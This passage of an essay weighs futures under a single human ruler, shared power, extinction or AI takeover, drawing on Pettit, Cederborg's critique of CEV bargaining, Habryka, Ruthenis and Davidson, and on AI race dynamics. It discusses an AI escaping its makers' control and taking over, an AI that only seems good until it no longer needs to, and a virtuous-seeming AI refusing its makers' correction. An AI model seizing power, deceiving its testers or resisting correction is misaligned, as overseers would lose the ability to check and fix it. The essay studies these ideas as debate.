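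They are more worried about threats. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to torture a billion animals unless Bob gives her half his land. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat to protect her reputation, the animals suffer although nobody wanted them to. Even a few such threats could spoil the future for people who think suffering matters much more than happiness. One ruler would be safer in this respect, since he could take Bob's land without threatening anything.

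### Living well at a master's pleasure

The comparison so far has been about what people get, but the philosopher Philip Pettit thinks it also matters whether somebody could take it away. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because he could start giving orders whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination. He later used the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her life is easy and her husband lets her do almost anything except eat macaroons, but he could change that whenever he wanted.

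Under a sole ruler, everybody would be in Nora's position, since he could take back whatever he had given them. They would also have good reason to flatter him and hide opinions he disliked, even if he had never punished anyone.

Not everyone thinks of freedom this way. Isaiah Berlin wrote in 1958 that a liberal-minded despot could allow his subjects a great deal of personal freedom, because he thought this kind of freedom depends on how much others interfere, not on who governs. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's critics, think it depends on how likely interference is. They say you lose very little freedom if your master will almost certainly leave you alone. But people can't know what a ruler would be like in a thousand years, so this view offers them little reassurance.

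Sharing power doesn't automatically end domination, because a majority that can do what it likes to a minority still dominates it. Pettit therefore wants courts, limits on government and ways for ordinary people to challenge decisions. These would give people some say over the future, which even a generous ruler might withhold.

### How one percent could take everything

A badly designed way of sharing power could be worse than no agreement at all. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an imaginary parliament for weighing moral theories against each other. A later version of CEV, Yudkowsky's plan for combining everyone's idealized wishes, borrowed the idea by giving each person a delegate who bargains with the others over what the AI should do. The delegates bargain as though a lottery might pick one of them to decide everything, so that even small groups have some influence.

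Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals people should give to a very powerful AI, noticed that this rule gives enormous power to cruel people. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, while the other 99 percent want heaven for all. Count heaven as 1, nothing as 0 and hell as −100. If there is no deal and a lottery picks the dictator, the result is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

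to each person in the majority. That is slightly worse than nothing. The cruel minority can therefore offer to leave everyone else out of hell in return for every star, and the majority's delegates should accept.

If hell is a million times as bad as heaven is good, the lottery is worth about −10,000 to the majority. Their delegates would then vote for a guaranteed punishment a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, rather than take the risk. This rule lets people who want to do worse things to others demand more for not doing them.

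Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a 2023 note on Arbital's CEV page. He called the flaw more than enough reason not to use the lottery as the starting point, and wrote that people who can't reliably spot such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", can't be trusted to build CEV. People discussing the plan had missed it for years, even though they were looking for flaws. The cruel delegates are telling the truth about what their people want, so the problem isn't bluffing, which a firm policy of ignoring threats might solve.

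Thomas Cederborg suggested a rule under which the AI would ignore any wish about a man named Steve unless the wish showed concern for Steve's welfare or Steve approved of the AI considering it. A wish to send Steve to hell would then have no weight in the bargaining, so nobody could demand concessions for giving it up. But the rule might discard some wishes that most people think reasonable, such as a widow's wish that her husband's murderer stay in prison. Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) argues that the problem this rule addresses affects any AI built to do what a group wants, because each person has almost no influence over what the group wants for them.

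That is a strong reason to choose the rules of shared power carefully, but it doesn't make one ruler safer. If a lottery chose the ruler, we could use the same sum to work out how much his rule would be worth to everyone else, and there would be no bargaining to prevent the worst outcome. People under a sole ruler also have no say in which of his wishes about them count.

### One ruler or nobody at all

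The sum is below zero, so extinction would be slightly better than a randomly chosen ruler in this example. Commenters on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* disagree most sharply about whether that is true of real people. Habryka thinks it would be "exceptionally dumb" to prevent a future under Putin's idealized values if doing so made an empty universe much more likely. Thane Ruthenis, who pictured the dictator with a small terrorized court, expects Putin with a very powerful AI to be worse than extinction.

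Their disagreement is partly about how likely Putin is to be cruel, but also about how to weigh a terrible future against a good one. Suppose a ruler has a chance *p* of creating a terrible future and otherwise creates a good one worth 1. If the terrible future is *h* times as bad as the good one is good, extinction is better when

h > (1 − p) / p.

| Chance of a terrible future | Extinction is better if the terrible future is more than |
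|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 times as bad |
| 1% | 99 times as bad |
| 3% | 32 times as bad |
| 9% | 10 times as bad |

Habryka put the chance that Putin enjoys torture at about 3 percent. Someone could accept that and still side with Ruthenis if they thought a galaxy of torture was fifty times as bad as a galaxy of happy people was good. Someone who weighed the two equally would side with Habryka even at 40 percent. The table makes rule by one person look too good, however, because it counts every future under a ruler who isn't cruel as good. A ruler who filled the universe with monuments, for example, might create almost no value.

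Some people put *h* very high. One critic of Habryka would prefer no future to a paradise in which a single person was tortured for as long as physics allows. Habryka asked how many happy lives it would take to make up for that person's suffering. The critic was less certain about a paradise for people already alive, because their own goals count for something. The critic would also accept a gamble that civilization as a whole had chosen, especially if individuals could opt out.

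Habryka pointed out that nearly any future under human control, even one under a kind ruler, looks bad to a strict negative utilitarian. Such a person's preference for extinction therefore isn't evidence that Putin is especially dangerous.

The comparison also leaves out the eight billion people who would die if humanity went extinct. Most of them would surely prefer to live under an ordinary dictator, as billions have done. One participant in the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that a bleak world can improve as long as people survive, while extinction is final. This is a good reason to prefer most dictatorships to extinction, but it is weaker for a sole ruler, who might never die and might lock in his values.

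Both positions are risky. Another commenter noted that Habryka's preference could lead to a future with no humans, or one with galaxies of torture. Under Ruthenis's, everyone might die to prevent a ruler who would have turned out well.

### One ruler or an AI with its own values

Habryka also prefers Putin's idealized values to those of a current chatbot, if the chatbot developed its values without human supervision. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson instead leans towards thinking that an AI that seized power would be less bad than a human who did.

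Davidson's main argument compares how people and AIs learn to behave. Evolution often rewarded people's ancestors for being selfish or cruel, and people today still gain from selfish acts that nobody notices. AI companies can watch their systems far more closely than parents can watch a child, and try to reward only good behaviour. An AI is also unlikely to be sadistic or to want revenge. It would probably have to be very capable to take over, so it might avoid disastrous mistakes a human ruler would make, though a ruler who listened to his AI's advice could avoid them too.

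The human and the AI in this comparison are both atypical. A person who tries to seize the world is more likely than average to be callous, narcissistic or vengeful. An AI that tries has escaped its makers' control, so part of its training must have failed. Davidson suggests that the failed part may be the one meant to make it obey, and that the part meant to make it kind may have worked better. If so, the AI might take over and then treat people fairly well.

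Davidson's evidence that AIs are nice came from the chatbots of early 2025, and he expected companies to train later systems much more on finishing tasks, such as writing software, and less on being kind. A system trained that way might care mostly about using resources well and finishing on time. The future it created could be nearly worthless even if it contained no cruelty.

Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* also pointed out that an AI can learn something quite different from what its trainers intended. In one case, researchers tried to teach a system to recognize tumours in photographs, and it learned to recognize rulers, presumably because doctors often place one next to a tumour. An AI that had learned the wrong goal could kill everyone without meaning them any harm, whereas hardly any human wants humanity to die out. After weighing the reasons Davidson gives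 on each side, one reader thought a human takeover would be better on average than an AI takeover, though with significant uncertainty.

Others doubted that a human ruler would keep other people alive. One thought Hitler might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced them with machines he liked better. The reply was that most of what people want beyond food and comfort, whether love or submission, has to come from other people. This would protect at least some people, though that is little comfort if the ruler wants submission.

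The choice between a ruler and an AI looks different if people hand power to an AI on purpose. One of Habryka's commenters proposed training an imaginary AI, Viraj, to have good character and putting it in charge. The commenter argued that anyone who can build a reliably obedient AI must already know a great deal about shaping what AIs want. By then, people would know much more about how to make an AI good, but no more than they do today about whether a particular human is good. The commenter concluded that if people had to trust somebody with everything, they should trust Viraj.

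The argument assumes that making an AI good is not much harder than making it obedient. But people can check obedience by giving an order, while an AI that only seems good might pass every test until it no longer needs to. If Viraj's makers had misunderstood some part of goodness, they would want to correct the mistake, and an AI confident in its own virtue might not let them. An obedient AI would accept the correction, but it would also follow harmful orders, such as an order to build a prison.

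Even a perfectly kind Viraj would be a master in Pettit's sense. Someone in the discussion of Davidson's essay suggested an AI guardian with a fixed term, after which people could elect another or do without one. This would remove much of the domination if the AI did step down. Such a guardian would also no longer be comparable to a sole ruler, whom nobody can remove.

### Should a country race its rival?

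People already use these rankings to decide how fast to build AI. Habryka tells people who want America to beat China that a future under Xi Jinping's values would be much better than no future, so it makes no sense to risk losing everything to keep him from winning.

To see what the argument turns on, suppose that a country which races has a 30 percent chance of causing extinction and otherwise wins. If it slows down, the chance of extinction falls to 10 percent, but each country then has a 45 percent chance of winning. Count a win for your own country as 1, extinction as 0 and a win for the rival as *v*. Racing is worth 0.7, and slowing down is worth

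0.45 + 0.45v.

Slowing down is therefore better if *v* is above about 0.56. Someone who expects the rival's ruler to produce a future 90 percent as good should slow down, while someone who expects him to produce hell should race. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows why opinions about one man's idealized values can affect national policy. One commenter worried that treating foreign leaders as evil gives AI companies a permanent argument for going faster.

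The case for racing also depends on your own side's victory being good, but the winner might be an American president or the head of an AI company, with no more restraint on him than Xi would have. If you expect a sole ruler from either country to be worse than extinction, winning the race doesn't help you. You then have more reason to want neither country to build an AI that obeys one person, and less reason to care which country is ahead.

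People who favour an AI like Viraj also argue that rival governments would have less to fear from each other's systems, because an AI that refuses cruel orders is less useful to a thief or a tyrant than one that obeys whoever controls it. The governments might even agree on which virtues to train. But each would have to believe that the other's AI really was virtuous, and either could easily call an obedient system virtuous.

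MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if there is a fair chance that many people would come to agree about what is good, you can probably do more by helping humanity survive and keeping its choices open than by racing to gather power for yourself. Gathering power may seem better if nobody else's values are likely to match yours, but in their example, a person who starts with a billionth of all power and increases it a hundredfold over a lifetime still controls only a ten-millionth of the world.

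Habryka doesn't want his optimism about rulers to encourage anyone to become one. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, he warns against handing the future to "whoever races the fastest", because promising to accept any winner rewards people for risking everybody's lives. He thinks the right policy is not to build superintelligence for a long while. He also suggests that it might be right to commit in advance to blowing everything up rather than letting the most reckless racer have the future, but only if that person's racing had made extinction significantly more likely.

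Such a commitment could deter a racer who believed it. But if he won anyway, carrying it out would mean killing everyone alive and destroying a future that Habryka expects to be fairly good. A racer who had read Habryka's post might reasonably doubt that anyone who agreed with it would do that.
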